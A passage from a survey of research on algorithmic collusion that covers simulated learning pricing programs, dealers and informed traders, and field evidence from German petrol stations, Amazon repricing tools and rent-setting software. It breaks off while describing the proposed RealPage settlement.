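In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues defend their conclusion by distinguishing random exploration from what they call mechanical exploration. Exploration was mechanical in Asker and colleagues' simulations, where sellers tried new prices only because their initial estimates were too high. Calvano and colleagues maintain that programs that explore randomly learn "genuinely collusive strategies".

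This is a good answer to anyone who treats those memoryless sellers as evidence about programs with memory, but not to den Boer and colleagues, whose two-price programs explore at random and still often end in strategies that are not equilibria. The distinction also affects one of Calvano and colleagues' own results. Their programs reached nearly the full monopoly profit when they started with very high estimates and did not explore at random. By Calvano and colleagues' later reasoning, the high prices in this variant are the ones that most need a separate test for punishment.

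#### Would competing firms choose these settings?

In most of these simulations, both firms use the same program with the same settings and start at the same time. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) instead let each firm choose its program's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor to maximise its own average profit over 40,000 periods. The programs sold identical products at seven possible prices, remembered the rival's last price and kept ε constant. Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million combinations of settings.

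In the only equilibrium found, both firms chose the same settings and prices were just slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required the firms to choose their settings jointly, with a different setting for each firm. Unlike Conjeaud's theorem about memoryless programs, this result includes the profits that firms lose while learning, which makes long exploration much less attractive.

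### Faster learning with newer algorithms

If a period lasts an hour, 850,000 periods are 97 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, asks whether a more modern algorithm can learn to collude sooner in the same kind of logit duopoly. He uses soft actor-critic, which represents both the value of each price and the pricing strategy with neural networks. It differs from Q-learning in three ways that affect speed:

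- Each update also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning changes a single entry in its table. The algorithm can therefore choose any price in a range instead of one from a short list.
- Unlike the epsilon-greedy rule, it experiments more where its estimates are uncertain and less where it already earns high profits.
- It maximises average profit per period, so it needs no discount factor. Frick points out that even a factor of 0.99 per half-hour would make next year's profits practically worthless.

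Frick's programs could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, or six years if prices are set hourly. This is much closer to what happened at German petrol stations, where margins rose over a couple of years after stations adopted pricing software, but it is still slow for a firm that has to learn in the market itself.

With the faster algorithm, punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable in only 36% of cases, compared with more than 95% in the original experiment. Where cuts were profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. The high prices in those cases do not fit the narrow definition of collusion, since they are not sustained by a threat of punishment. But a firm would gain so little from a cut that it might not notice its program's mistake. The market was as simple as in the earlier work, with two identical firms, constant costs, no random changes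 in demand and no entry.

### Programs that set prices and advertising bids

Online sellers often use software to set both their prices and their advertising bids. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated two Q-learners that made both decisions on a platform like Amazon. The winner of an advertising auction appears at the top of the search results, above the ordinary listings. Some customers look only at the top of the page because they find it too much effort to search further.

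When many customers do this, the top position is valuable, so sellers in the competitive equilibrium bid a lot for it and pass some of the cost on to customers. Zhao and Berman's programs learned to bid less. If search costs were high, the savings on advertising outweighed the programs' tendency to raise prices, and prices ended below the competitive level. More customers bought, and the sellers earned more. The profit-gain index would be misleading in such a market, because sellers' profits are above the competitive level while their prices are below it.

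The platform loses advertising revenue but earns more commission on the additional sales. Raising the minimum bid does not help it much, because the programs then coordinate on even lower bids. It can recover some of the lost revenue by charging a higher commission, and customers and sellers are still better off.

Zhao and Berman also examined Amazon data for more than 2,000 search terms and about two million products. Where they estimated search costs to be high, greater use of pricing algorithms was associated with lower prices, as in the simulations. The data support the prediction only indirectly, because they could not observe which sellers used algorithms and inferred it from how closely sellers' prices moved together.

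## Simulations of algorithmic traders and market makers

Dealers in financial markets, also called market makers, quote prices at which they will buy or sell an asset. Their clients may know more than they do about what the asset is worth. Clients with good news are keener to buy, so a dealer sells most often when the asset turns out to be valuable. Economists call this adverse selection.

Suppose a share will pay either 90 or 110, with equal probability, and clients buy 40% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. The shares that dealers sell then pay 102 on average, so a dealer who charged the overall average of 100 would lose money. In Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom's standard 1985 model, competition brings the price to dealers' break-even level, which is 102 here.

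Informed traders have the opposite problem, because a large order moves the price against them. A dealer who sees the order infers that someone may have private information. Informed traders therefore hide their knowledge by ordering less than they would if their orders didn't affect the price. Albert Kyle modelled this behaviour in another 1985 paper.

### Dealers who learn what to charge

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, simulated two epsilon-greedy dealers in the Glosten–Milgrom model. A million clients arrive one after another, and each asks both dealers for a quote on one share. A client buys from the cheaper dealer if the quote is below her valuation, which is the share's payoff plus a private amount that reflects how badly she needs to trade. The share then pays off, and each dealer updates its estimate for the price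 it quoted. The exploration rate falls over time. The dealers have no memory of past quotes, so they cannot punish each other.

Across 1,000 runs, the two dealers usually settled on the same price and shared the clients. They charged more when clients were better informed, even though nothing in their program represents adverse selection. But they also charged well above the break-even price, and this markup was larger without adverse selection than with it.

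The markup persists because dealers find it hard to learn that undercutting pays. In the example, suppose that both dealers quote 104 and clients still buy as often as before. Each dealer sells to a quarter of all clients and earns 2 per sale, or 0.50 per client. A dealer that cut its price to 103.50 would sell to half of all clients and earn an average of 0.75 per client. But with any one client it would earn nothing, gain 13.50 or lose 6.50, so it would have to try the lower price about 800 times before the typical error in its average profit fell to 0.25, the extra profit per client from undercutting. With a constant step of 0.01, the typical error never falls below about 0.50.

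The gain from cutting prices also shrinks as prices fall. A dealer who cuts from 103.50 to 103 gains only 0.125 per client. In the simulations, prices fell early in training and then stopped above the competitive level, because by then the dealers explored too rarely to detect the remaining gains. When exploration declined more slowly, prices ended closer to the competitive level.

Noise raises prices in the dealer market studied by Colliard and colleagues. Markups were larger when clients' private valuations varied more, because a dealer's profit at a given price then varied more too. They use the same reasoning to explain why adverse selection lowers markups. If most buyers appear when the payoff is high, the payoffs of the shares sold vary less, and the dealer gets a clearer signal. By contrast, noise lowered prices among the UCB sellers of Hansen and colleagues, because it stopped identical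 programs from synchronizing their experiments. The epsilon-greedy dealers already experiment independently, so noise only makes their estimates less accurate.

A dealer has little reason to experiment for longer. When Colliard and colleagues let the dealers choose their own learning and exploration rates, the original settings were optimal for each one. Extra experiments cost money, and a dealer that discovers it can gain by undercutting keeps that gain only until its rival discovers this too.

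Two changes to the market had effects that standard theory does not predict:

- **More dealers.** Two dealers are enough for competitive prices in theory, but in the simulations prices kept falling as more dealers entered. A dealer that shares its clients with many others gains more by undercutting them all, so it learns this sooner. Colliard and colleagues note that a 2019 study of Canadian stocks by Brogaard and Garriott found the same pattern when high-frequency market makers entered.
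- **A smaller tick.** The tick is the smallest permitted difference between two prices. Reducing it makes undercutting cheaper, but it also adds prices to the list, so dealers try each one less often. Below a certain tick size, the second effect dominates and spreads widen.

Other simulations of learning dealers differ in how easily high prices arise. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) summarises three of them. Cartea and colleagues (2022) used bandit algorithms, arguing that real dealers can seldom observe what their rivals do. High prices arose only if the dealers used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time, and they disappeared with five or more dealers. Learning was also very slow, and Cartea and colleagues concluded that regulators need not worry. Han (2022) found that adding dealers did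 not necessarily bring prices down. Cont and Xiong (2024) used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the table of estimates, and their dealers' spreads stayed above the competitive benchmark.

Cartea and colleagues identified conditions under which programs tend to synchronize their behavior. The markup that Colliard and colleagues found comes from errors each dealer makes on its own, so there is less reason to expect it to disappear when dealers use different software.

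### Traders who know what the asset is worth

Two informed traders can earn more by both holding back. Suppose that an asset is worth 1 more than the market expects and that every share ordered raises its price by 0.01. If the traders choose their orders independently or as a cartel, the results are:

| | Order of each | Price rises by | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 33.3 | 0.67 | 11.1 |
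| Cartel | 25 | 0.50 | 12.5 |

This is Cournot competition in another form. If only one trader breaks from the cartel, its most profitable order is 37.5 shares, which earns it 14.1 and its partner 9.4.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced such traders with epsilon-greedy Q-learners. A new short-lived asset trades in each period. The learners know its value, and they remember the previous period's price and value. They trade alongside three other participants:

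- noise traders, whose orders are random
- investors who ignore news and simply buy more when the price is low
- a market maker, which estimates from past data how to set the price so as to keep both its inventory and its pricing errors small

Each experiment had 1,000 runs, in which exploration decayed to zero. The learners earned more than the Nash profit at every noise level, but the reasons differed between levels.

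#### Punishment when prices are informative

With little noise and many investors who ignore news, the price reveals how aggressively the informed traders have been trading. The profit-gain index averaged about 0.75, which meant profits were about 10% above the Nash level. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the learners' memory, the index fell to zero. That change also shrank each learner's table from 46,500 estimates to 1,500, so the drop alone doesn't prove that punishment kept profits above the Nash level.

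The learners' reactions to forced shocks are better evidence. Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that moved the price as an extra order from one of the traders would have. When the noise order was 0.25% of a learner's usual order, the learners did not react in the next period. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount in all three cases. They also traded somewhat more aggressively in the period after that. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until the price moves suspiciously far, then compete for a while. If the learners had only been drifting back to their usual behavior, they would have reacted more to larger shocks.

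#### Biased learning when prices are noisy

In simulations with a lot of noise, the learners did not react when Dou and colleagues forced one of them to trade more. The learners limited their trading because they undervalued large orders.

When noise traders happen to buy at the same time as a learner, they push up the price it pays, and it loses the most on large orders. After a few such losses, the learner's estimate for a large order falls so far that the greedy rule stops choosing it, and the estimate stays too low. Good luck can make the estimate too high, but then the learner keeps placing the order and soon corrects the mistake. Only the pessimistic errors last, and they affect large orders the most. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning and compare its effect to risk aversion that nobody programmed.

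The same bias appeared at every noise level when few investors ignored news. The market maker then focuses on setting an accurate price, informed traders have to hide their information more carefully, and the price reveals too little about their orders for punishment to work.

The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Punishment | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Profits fall | Profits rise |
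| Learners care less about the future | Profits fall | Little effect |
| More informed traders | Profits fall once there are four or more | Profits fall |

Profits therefore fall and then rise as noise increases. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues also report that under biased learning, profits increase with the step size, because a learner that forgets faster is more easily misled by a few bad results.

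Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion. In the opinion piece *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects that the word implies a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. In the narrow sense of collusion, which requires a threat of punishment but no agreement, only the first mechanism qualifies. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not count the second, but argue that it does similar damage to the market.

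### A re-examination of the trading results

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether learning traders punish each other. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for a period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Most of the traders they tested used large language models, but they also repeated the Q-learning experiments in a version of Kyle's market without the investors who ignore news.

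Their index Δ measures how hard the traders trade, not how much they earn. It is 0 if total orders are at the Nash level and 1 if they are at the cartel level. The table translates their results into the earlier example, where each trader orders 33.3 shares in the Nash equilibrium and 25 in the cartel:

| Learners | Δ | Equivalent order | Rival's response to a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking (discount factor 0.95) | 0.86 | 26.2 | 0.000 ± 0.003 |
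| Myopic (discount factor 0) | 1.24 | 23.0 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With counterfactual updates | −0.10 | 34.2 | – |

The response is the change in the rival's order per unit of the asset's value. The Nash order on this scale is about 0.71, so a response of 0.002 is negligible. A forward-looking learner that deviated gained 0.053, more than a fifth of its one-period Nash profit, and its rival did not punish it.

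A Δ of 1.24 means that the traders restricted their orders even more than a cartel would. Profits fall once orders drop below the cartel level, so no cartel would choose this. In the example, orders of 23 shares earn each trader 12.4 instead of 12.5. An index of average profit therefore could not have exceeded 1, and it would have made these traders look like a slightly imperfect cartel. The myopic learners put no weight on future profits and so had no reason to fear punishment, yet they traded less than the forward-looking ones.

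Counterfactual updates almost eliminated the effect by correcting the estimates for orders the learners had stopped placing. The remaining Δ of −0.10 means the traders ordered slightly more than in the Nash equilibrium.

Tran and Yu isolated the bias by letting a single myopic learner trade without rivals, which ruled out collusion. The learner still ordered too little, by about 0.91√α, where α is the step size and the best order is 1. The random error in a constant-step estimate also grows roughly with √α, which is consistent with noise causing the bias. The shortfall was about 35% at the step size of 0.15 that Tran and Yu used, and would be about 9% at 0.01.

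If both traders in the example have a bias of this size, each orders 35% less than its best response to the other, and they end up ordering 24.5 shares each, almost the same as the 25 each would order in a cartel. An observer who saw only orders, prices and profits could not tell them from a cartel, even though each trader would make the same mistake if it traded alone.

#### How much punishment remains

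Tran and Yu also re-created the low-noise market in which Dou and colleagues had found punishment. The rival traded harder after a deviation in all five sets of runs, but the response was statistically significant in only three. The response averaged 0.41, compared with a Nash order of about 167 implied by that market's parameters. Deviating still increased profit, but only by about 1% of a period's Nash profit. Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learners enforce collusion in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues but not in trading.

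This conclusion may be too strong for the low-noise case. Dou and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 in their main experiments and trained their learners for at least 20 million periods. A learner with a step size of 0.15 discounts old information fifteen times faster and has noisier estimates, which makes it harder to learn a strategy that depends on small price differences. A comparison at the same step size would show whether the market or the settings cause the weak response.

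The two studies agree about noisy markets, and Tran and Yu's calculations show why punishment is so difficult there. In Kyle's model, the market maker adjusts its prices to the amount of noise. If a trader deviates from the cartel when the asset's value is one standard deviation from its average, total orders change by only a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise. Rivals who punished every change of that size would mostly be reacting to noise.

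The collusion index Δ can mislead even when traders have learned nothing about the market. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train small language models against copies of themselves, and one model learned always to order a quantity equal to the asset's value. This rule gave a Δ of 1.18 in a market with a lot of noise trading. With half as much noise, a similarly trained model had a Δ of −1.62, far more competitive than Nash. An informed trader should double its order when noise trading doubles, because the extra noise helps conceal the order. A fixed order can therefore look collusive in one market and too competitive in another.

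Language models that traded without such training also did not punish. Across 140 tests of traders not told to punish, including the trained ones, only two responses were significantly above zero, about as many as expected by chance.

### A hundred traders with costly information

Most of these simulations have between two and ten traders. Pastushkov simulated 100, all using the UCB rule. Each trader decides whether to pay for a signal that reveals the asset's next payoff, and then invests 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its wealth. The price is total investment divided by a fixed number of shares, capped at the most that traders think a share is worth.

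An example with two informed traders shows why they might hold back. Suppose that each has 1,000 to invest, apart from what the signal cost, and that there are 100 shares, each of which will pay 10:

| | Other invests 1% | Other invests 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Trader invests 1% | 490 | 28 |
| Trader invests 25% | 712 | 250 |

These are the trader's profits. Investing 25% is more profitable whatever the other trader does, but both earn more if both invest 1% than if both invest 25%. A share that pays 10 costs 0.20 in the first case and 5 in the second.

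Ordinary market power should matter little among 100 traders. If all were equally rich and informed and could invest any amount, the Nash price would be 99% of the payoff. Pastushkov nevertheless found that traders frequently settled on what he calls pseudo-collusion, Cartea and colleagues' term for choosing individually unprofitable strategies that benefit all traders, without any punishment. This contradicts the finding that five dealers are enough to restore competition. However, all his traders used the same rule, UCB, and Cartea and colleagues had found that sharing a rule is one of the conditions for high prices. Copies of UCB also synchronize more easily than copies of the other rules. The result therefore shows that having many traders may not be enough to ensure competition when they all run the same program, but not that a varied group of traders would behave this way.

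When information was cheap, traders who accounted for their own effect on the price made prices less accurate than competitive traders would have, as Kyle had predicted in 1989. They could make prices more accurate than competitive traders would have when information was expensive.

### Liquidity, price accuracy and stability

A market is liquid if people can trade in it without moving the price much or paying a wide spread. In the simulations, learning dealers reduce liquidity directly by charging more than they need to cover their losses to informed clients. Learning traders reduce it indirectly when punishment or bias keeps their orders down. In both cases, Dou and colleagues found that higher profits for the informed traders went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. In the two-trader example, the price moves two thirds of the way to the asset's true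 value in the Nash equilibrium but only halfway under a cartel.

Who loses money to the two learning traders depends on the amount of noise in the market. With many investors who ignore news and little noise, each learner earned about 54 per period and those investors lost about 108. With more noise, the investors lost 88 and the noise traders 20. With extreme noise, the noise traders lost about 125, while the investors gained 16 because buying low and selling high put them on the same side as the learners. The market maker roughly broke even in each case. Most of the 54 is what an informed trader would earn in the Nash equilibrium, and only about a tenth comes from the learners holding back their trading.

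Dealers also raise their prices more readily than they lower them after a shock. After training, Colliard and colleagues changed the volatility of the asset, which changes how much dealers lose to informed clients. When these losses rose, the dealers quickly raised their prices, even though they no longer experimented. Their usual price had become less profitable, so its estimate fell below that of a higher price. When the losses fell, the dealers kept their prices unchanged, because their usual price had become more profitable and still had the highest estimate. A temporary rise in volatility could therefore leave spreads wider long after it ends, unless dealers start to experiment again.

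The programs were also slow to learn from trades. In another version of the market, two clients arrived before the asset paid off. If the first client buys, the asset is probably worth more, and if she doesn't, it is probably worth less. The dealers raised their prices too much after a purchase and lowered them too little when the first client didn't buy. On average they charged the second client more than the first, whereas competitive dealers would charge the second client less. Each dealer had to learn separate prices for the two cases, with fewer clients to learn from in each.

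Larger disturbances are a matter of conjecture. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI-based trading programs could trigger the next financial crisis. This could happen if many programs made the same mistake at once. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that naive traders can produce accurate market prices if their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel out. Programs that share training data or an underlying model may also share errors. Dou and colleagues expect traders to end up with similar programs. They argue that if one trader adopted a better program, its rivals would have to follow until none of them earned much, so all may prefer to keep the basic version. Dou and colleagues have not tested the argument's assumption that traders would foresee this race and refrain from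 starting it.

None of these simulations could produce a crash of the usual kind. Every asset pays off within a period or two, so nobody buys hoping to resell at a higher price, and falling prices never force anyone to sell. Dou and colleagues leave bubbles and crashes to future work. The simulated trading markets also lack order books, assets whose prices affect each other, and traders with different time horizons.

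The learning times are also unrealistic. Dou and colleagues' learners took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which is about 3 to 8,500 years at one trade per second during US stock exchange hours. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This removes most of the delay, but the programs would still have to adapt to their actual rivals, as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs did.

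It is also unclear how many firms use Q-learning. Dou and colleagues describe it as widely adopted and cite the Commission's approval of a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. The approval shows that exchanges use learning programs, but not that they use Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in algorithmic pricing. The over-pruning bias could still appear in other programs, since it requires only noisy profits, a preference for the actions that have earned the most, and too little retesting of the others.

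## Evidence from markets that use pricing algorithms

Researchers who simulate a market can inspect each program's estimates, wipe its memory or force it to cut its price. In real markets they usually see only prices, sometimes along with costs, sales or occupancy. They rarely know which firms use a pricing program, and almost never know whether it learns, how often it experiments or what data it uses. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, add that firms that buy pricing software may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their prices, and that any increase in margins from the software may come from better demand prediction rather than weaker competition.

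### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public authority within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record lists the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

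Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, list four markers of adoption: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals, and the reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week when a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

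Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so simply comparing them with other stations would be misleading. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise the software, but it is unlikely to base that decision on one station's local market. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, with no such increase at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, but did not rise if only some did.

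In a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, which used three markers instead of four, the average margin in two-station markets without adoption was 8.4 cents per litre.

| Adoption | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One station | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both stations | +3.2 | 1.2 |
| Both, first six months | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | +1.2 | 0.6 |
| Both, after more than a year | +3.9 | 1.8 |

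The increase of 3.2 cents is 38% of the usual margin, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 66%. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets. According to the draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted. However, the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a year of no effect from a gradual rise that began immediately.

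#### Learned punishment or a matching rule?

The stations' behaviour changed along with their margins. Once both had adopted pricing algorithms, the probability that a station responded to a rival's price cut with its own cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but stations did not become quicker to follow price increases. Before adoption, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about 10% of days. Afterwards, it almost never did. Assad and colleagues suggest that the algorithms learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable.

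Learned punishment would look like this, but a person could also have written a rule to match every price cut. Shell introduced such a rule in Germany in 2015, promising customers with loyalty cards the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Assad and colleagues cite two studies that found this promise quickly raised average petrol prices. Their own results hold when the Shell stations are excluded, but the episode shows that price matching can raise prices in this market without any learning. The growth in matching over time, from 6 percentage points in the first six months to 23 after a year, fits learning better, though station owners who gradually adjusted their settings could also have produced it.

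Assad and colleagues also consider whether the programs had simply failed to learn to compete. They argue that margins would then have been high from the start and might have fallen later. That is not true of every such failure, because the demand-fitting firms studied by Baek and colleagues can start near the Nash price and move away from it as their price histories become correlated. A better reason to doubt this explanation is that the petrol stations responded to their rivals' prices within minutes, whereas the demand-fitting firms ignore them.

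The draft also describes a program by the Danish company a2i Systems, the only vendor of pricing software for petrol stations that has published much about its product. The program uses a neural network to predict results from data such as sales, traffic and rivals' prices, and then chooses a price. The vendor's description mentions neither Q-learning nor any experiments. It is unclear whether German stations used this program. Harrington (2024) writes that they widely adopted it, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it was never active in Germany. The data also do not show whether competing stations used the same vendor, so shared software remains another possible explanation.

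### Real and simulated learning times

According to Frick, these stations change prices about once per hour. In the 2021 draft, stations with a jump in the number of daily price changes went from six changes a day to nine. The table converts simulated learning times to calendar time at both speeds.

| Simulated learners | Periods | One price per hour | Nine prices per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners with memory (Calvano and colleagues) | 850,000 | 97 years | 259 years |
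| Frick's faster algorithm | 50,000 | 6 years | 15 years |
| Learners without memory or random trials (Asker and colleagues) | up to 4,600 | 6 months | 17 months |
| Firms that fit demand curves, after exploring (Baek and colleagues) | 50 | 2 days | 6 days |

Assad and colleagues see the one-year delay as consistent with the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, in which profits barely change for the first 500,000 periods. At one minute per period, that is 347 days, but the firm would have to set a new price every minute, day and night. Frick points out that a period must also last long enough for customers to respond to the new price and for the firm to observe its profit. Q-learners that had no training before they were used at gas stations could not have learned to collude by 2018.

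Training in advance could shorten the delay. Clark and Ershov report that commercial programs first learn from historical data and then update as new data arrive. But the programs would still have to adapt to their actual rivals. This took the trained programs of Calvano and colleagues up to a tenth of the original learning time, which could still be several years at one price per hour.

The firms that fit demand curves have the opposite problem, because their prices would rise within days. But if they updated their estimates only once a week, 50 periods would take about a year. Researchers cannot use the delay to identify the mechanism without knowing how often the software re-estimates demand. People can be just as slow to raise prices. Frick notes that the German timing resembles an earlier case at Australian petrol stations, where human price setters learned to coordinate. Assad and colleagues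 add that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise their prices.

### Fixed rules on Amazon

Amazon sellers can buy repricing tools that respond automatically to rivals' prices. Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, obtained data from a company that sells one. The data cover August 2018 to March 2020 and include the rules that sellers chose as well as their prices, so the mechanism is much easier to identify than at the petrol stations.

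Most tools offered variants of two rules. An undercutting rule prices slightly below the cheapest relevant rival until it reaches a minimum set by the seller. A resetting rule does the same but regularly jumps back to a high price, in the hope that rivals will follow. Their effects on prices differed sharply:

- When sellers began to use a repricing tool, their own prices fell by 16.93% and market prices by 9.67%.
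- When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

A technical problem at the company helps show that resets caused rivals to raise their prices. Its system sometimes could not keep up, so it skipped some scheduled resets for reasons that had little to do with the product. Competitors' prices were on average 1.2% higher on days when a reset went through than on days when the system skipped one, and the price of the offer that Amazon displayed most prominently was 1.9% higher.

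A simple example shows how such rules keep prices up. Two sellers with no costs sell the same product, and the cheaper one sells 20 − p units at price p. They take turns undercutting each other by 1, but one seller raises its price to 16 whenever undercutting would bring it down to 4. The lower of the two prices then repeatedly falls from 15 to 5 and averages 9.6, close to the monopoly price of 10. Neither seller learns from its profits or punishes the other. Musolff's model predicts that prices in these cycles average the monopoly price, and that prices would rise a lot if more sellers adopted resetting. Such cycles were still relatively rare in the data.

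Almost all resets in daily cycles happened between 1 and 9 a.m. Chicago time, when few customers were buying and a high price lost few sales. Light and Wang cite this shared timing as a reason to expect correlated experiments. But a reset is an experiment only if the tool learns from the result, and the tool in Musolff's data did not use sales to set prices. If a seller did estimate demand from nightly resets, its rivals' simultaneous price increases and the small number of customers would bias the estimate in opposite directions, as they would during sales events.

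Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe another way simple rules can raise prices. They find that some online retailers can change prices more often than their rivals and respond automatically to rivals' prices, and show that this can lead to higher prices even in a competitive equilibrium. Their theory predicts that prices should rise when only one of two stations has the faster technology, but Assad and colleagues tested this on German petrol stations and found no clear change.

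People still choose the pricing rules, and the software can influence their choice. In an experiment described in ZEW's *How Pricing Algorithms Are Changing the Competitive Landscape* (2026), a repricing tool's preset strategies, warnings and AI recommendations affected which strategies people picked and could lead to higher prices.

### How deployed programs explore

There is little direct evidence about experimentation by commercial pricing programs. The closest is *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024), a survey of vendors' websites that found 185 repricing tools from 130 firms in 2021. Vendors claimed that 101 of these tools used AI, but described only 50 as self-learning. Vendors that explained how their tools learned usually mentioned either the seller's past sales or A/B tests, which compare the results of different prices.

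A/B tests are a form of exploration, so some tools apparently do experiment, but the evidence for these tests comes from marketing claims that Calzolari and Hanspach could not verify. The survey does not report how often the tools experiment, whether they ever stop, or whether they choose test prices at random. It therefore does not show whether real exploration rates are above or below the thresholds in the proofs.

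Light and Wang cite two large price experiments, one on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba that involved more than 100 million customers and another on Airbnb. To find out whether such experiments bias competing sellers' estimates, researchers would also need to know what rivals were testing at the same time.

### Rent-setting software

American landlords began adopting pricing software around 2005. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, one company, RealPage, now has more than 80% of the market. RealPage faces antitrust lawsuits over its products. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings uses a RealPage algorithm.

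In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), Calder-Wang and Kim collected data by hand on which management companies had adopted pricing software and combined it with the rents and occupancy of individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. They found that the software made rents more responsive to the market, with adopters lowering rents faster in downturns and charging more in recoveries. They also found lower occupancy during recoveries in markets where more landlords used the software.

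Higher rents and emptier buildings could result from coordination, or from landlords independently holding apartments empty in the hope of a better tenant later. To separate these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated a model of renters' demand and tested different assumptions about how landlords set rents. The data were more consistent with a model in which landlords using the same software maximise their joint profit. In that model, rents for 4.2 million apartments were an average of $25 a month higher than under independent pricing, or about $1.3 billion a year in total.

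For an apartment that rents for $1,500, the increase would be 1.7%. A PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argues that fixed capacity can explain why the increase is so small. When most buildings are nearly full, a landlord that raises its rent loses few tenants to rivals, because the rivals have few vacant apartments. Coordinating with them therefore adds little to the landlord's profit.

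Of the three markets, rental housing has the best evidence for an effect of shared software, because the test links joint pricing to landlords that use the same product. But the test does not show how the software has this effect. Landlords might be sharing private data, following common recommendations or, if their price experiments move together, making the same estimation errors. Shared data is a simpler explanation than shared errors, but it need not mean collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that information from other landlords can change the rent a landlord charges even when they are all still competing. Their preliminary study develops a model to separate this effect from coordination.

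### Which of the proved mechanisms appear in the field

No field study has directly observed any of the mechanisms that researchers have proved for learning programs. The resetting rules Musolff studied are the best-documented way that pricing software raises prices, and they involve no learning.

| Mechanism | Evidence from real markets |
|---|---|
| Mean-based learners converge to the Nash price | None |
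| Spontaneous coupling between learners without memory | None |
| Correlated experiments bias demand estimates | Price changes on Amazon often coincide, but nobody has measured the correlation between sellers' experiments |
| Estimates stay biased after experiments fade or stop | None |
| Programs with memory learn to punish price cuts | German petrol stations behave in a similar way, but a fixed matching rule could explain it |

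Evidence is also lacking for the competitive mechanism, in which algorithms learn the Nash price. Amazon sellers' repricing tools lowered prices by following rules to undercut rivals, not by learning. This lack of evidence does not show that the learning mechanisms are rare, because spontaneous coupling and biased demand estimates can produce the same prices as ordinary coordination. Researchers who see only prices could easily have overlooked these mechanisms.

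## Tests and remedies for regulators and market designers

High prices are not illegal in themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and recent court decisions require evidence of an express agreement. The Supreme Court has called tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high because they recognise their shared interests, "not in itself unlawful". So even programs that learn to punish price cuts may be legal if nobody agreed to use them that way. Coupled learners and firms with biased demand estimates are even further from an agreement, because their high prices don't depend on anyone recognising a shared interest.

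*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that courts prefer this rule partly because they can establish whether firms communicated. It is also hard to think of a remedy for tacit collusion. In 1988 Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Courts sometimes infer a conspiracy from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that tends to rule out independent action, and two programs that learn separately are acting independently.

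### The law at the end of 2026

The US government's case against RealPage, the rent-setting software company, relies on agreements between people. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use it in a way that aligned their rents. The proposed settlement of November 2025 would impose these terms, among others:

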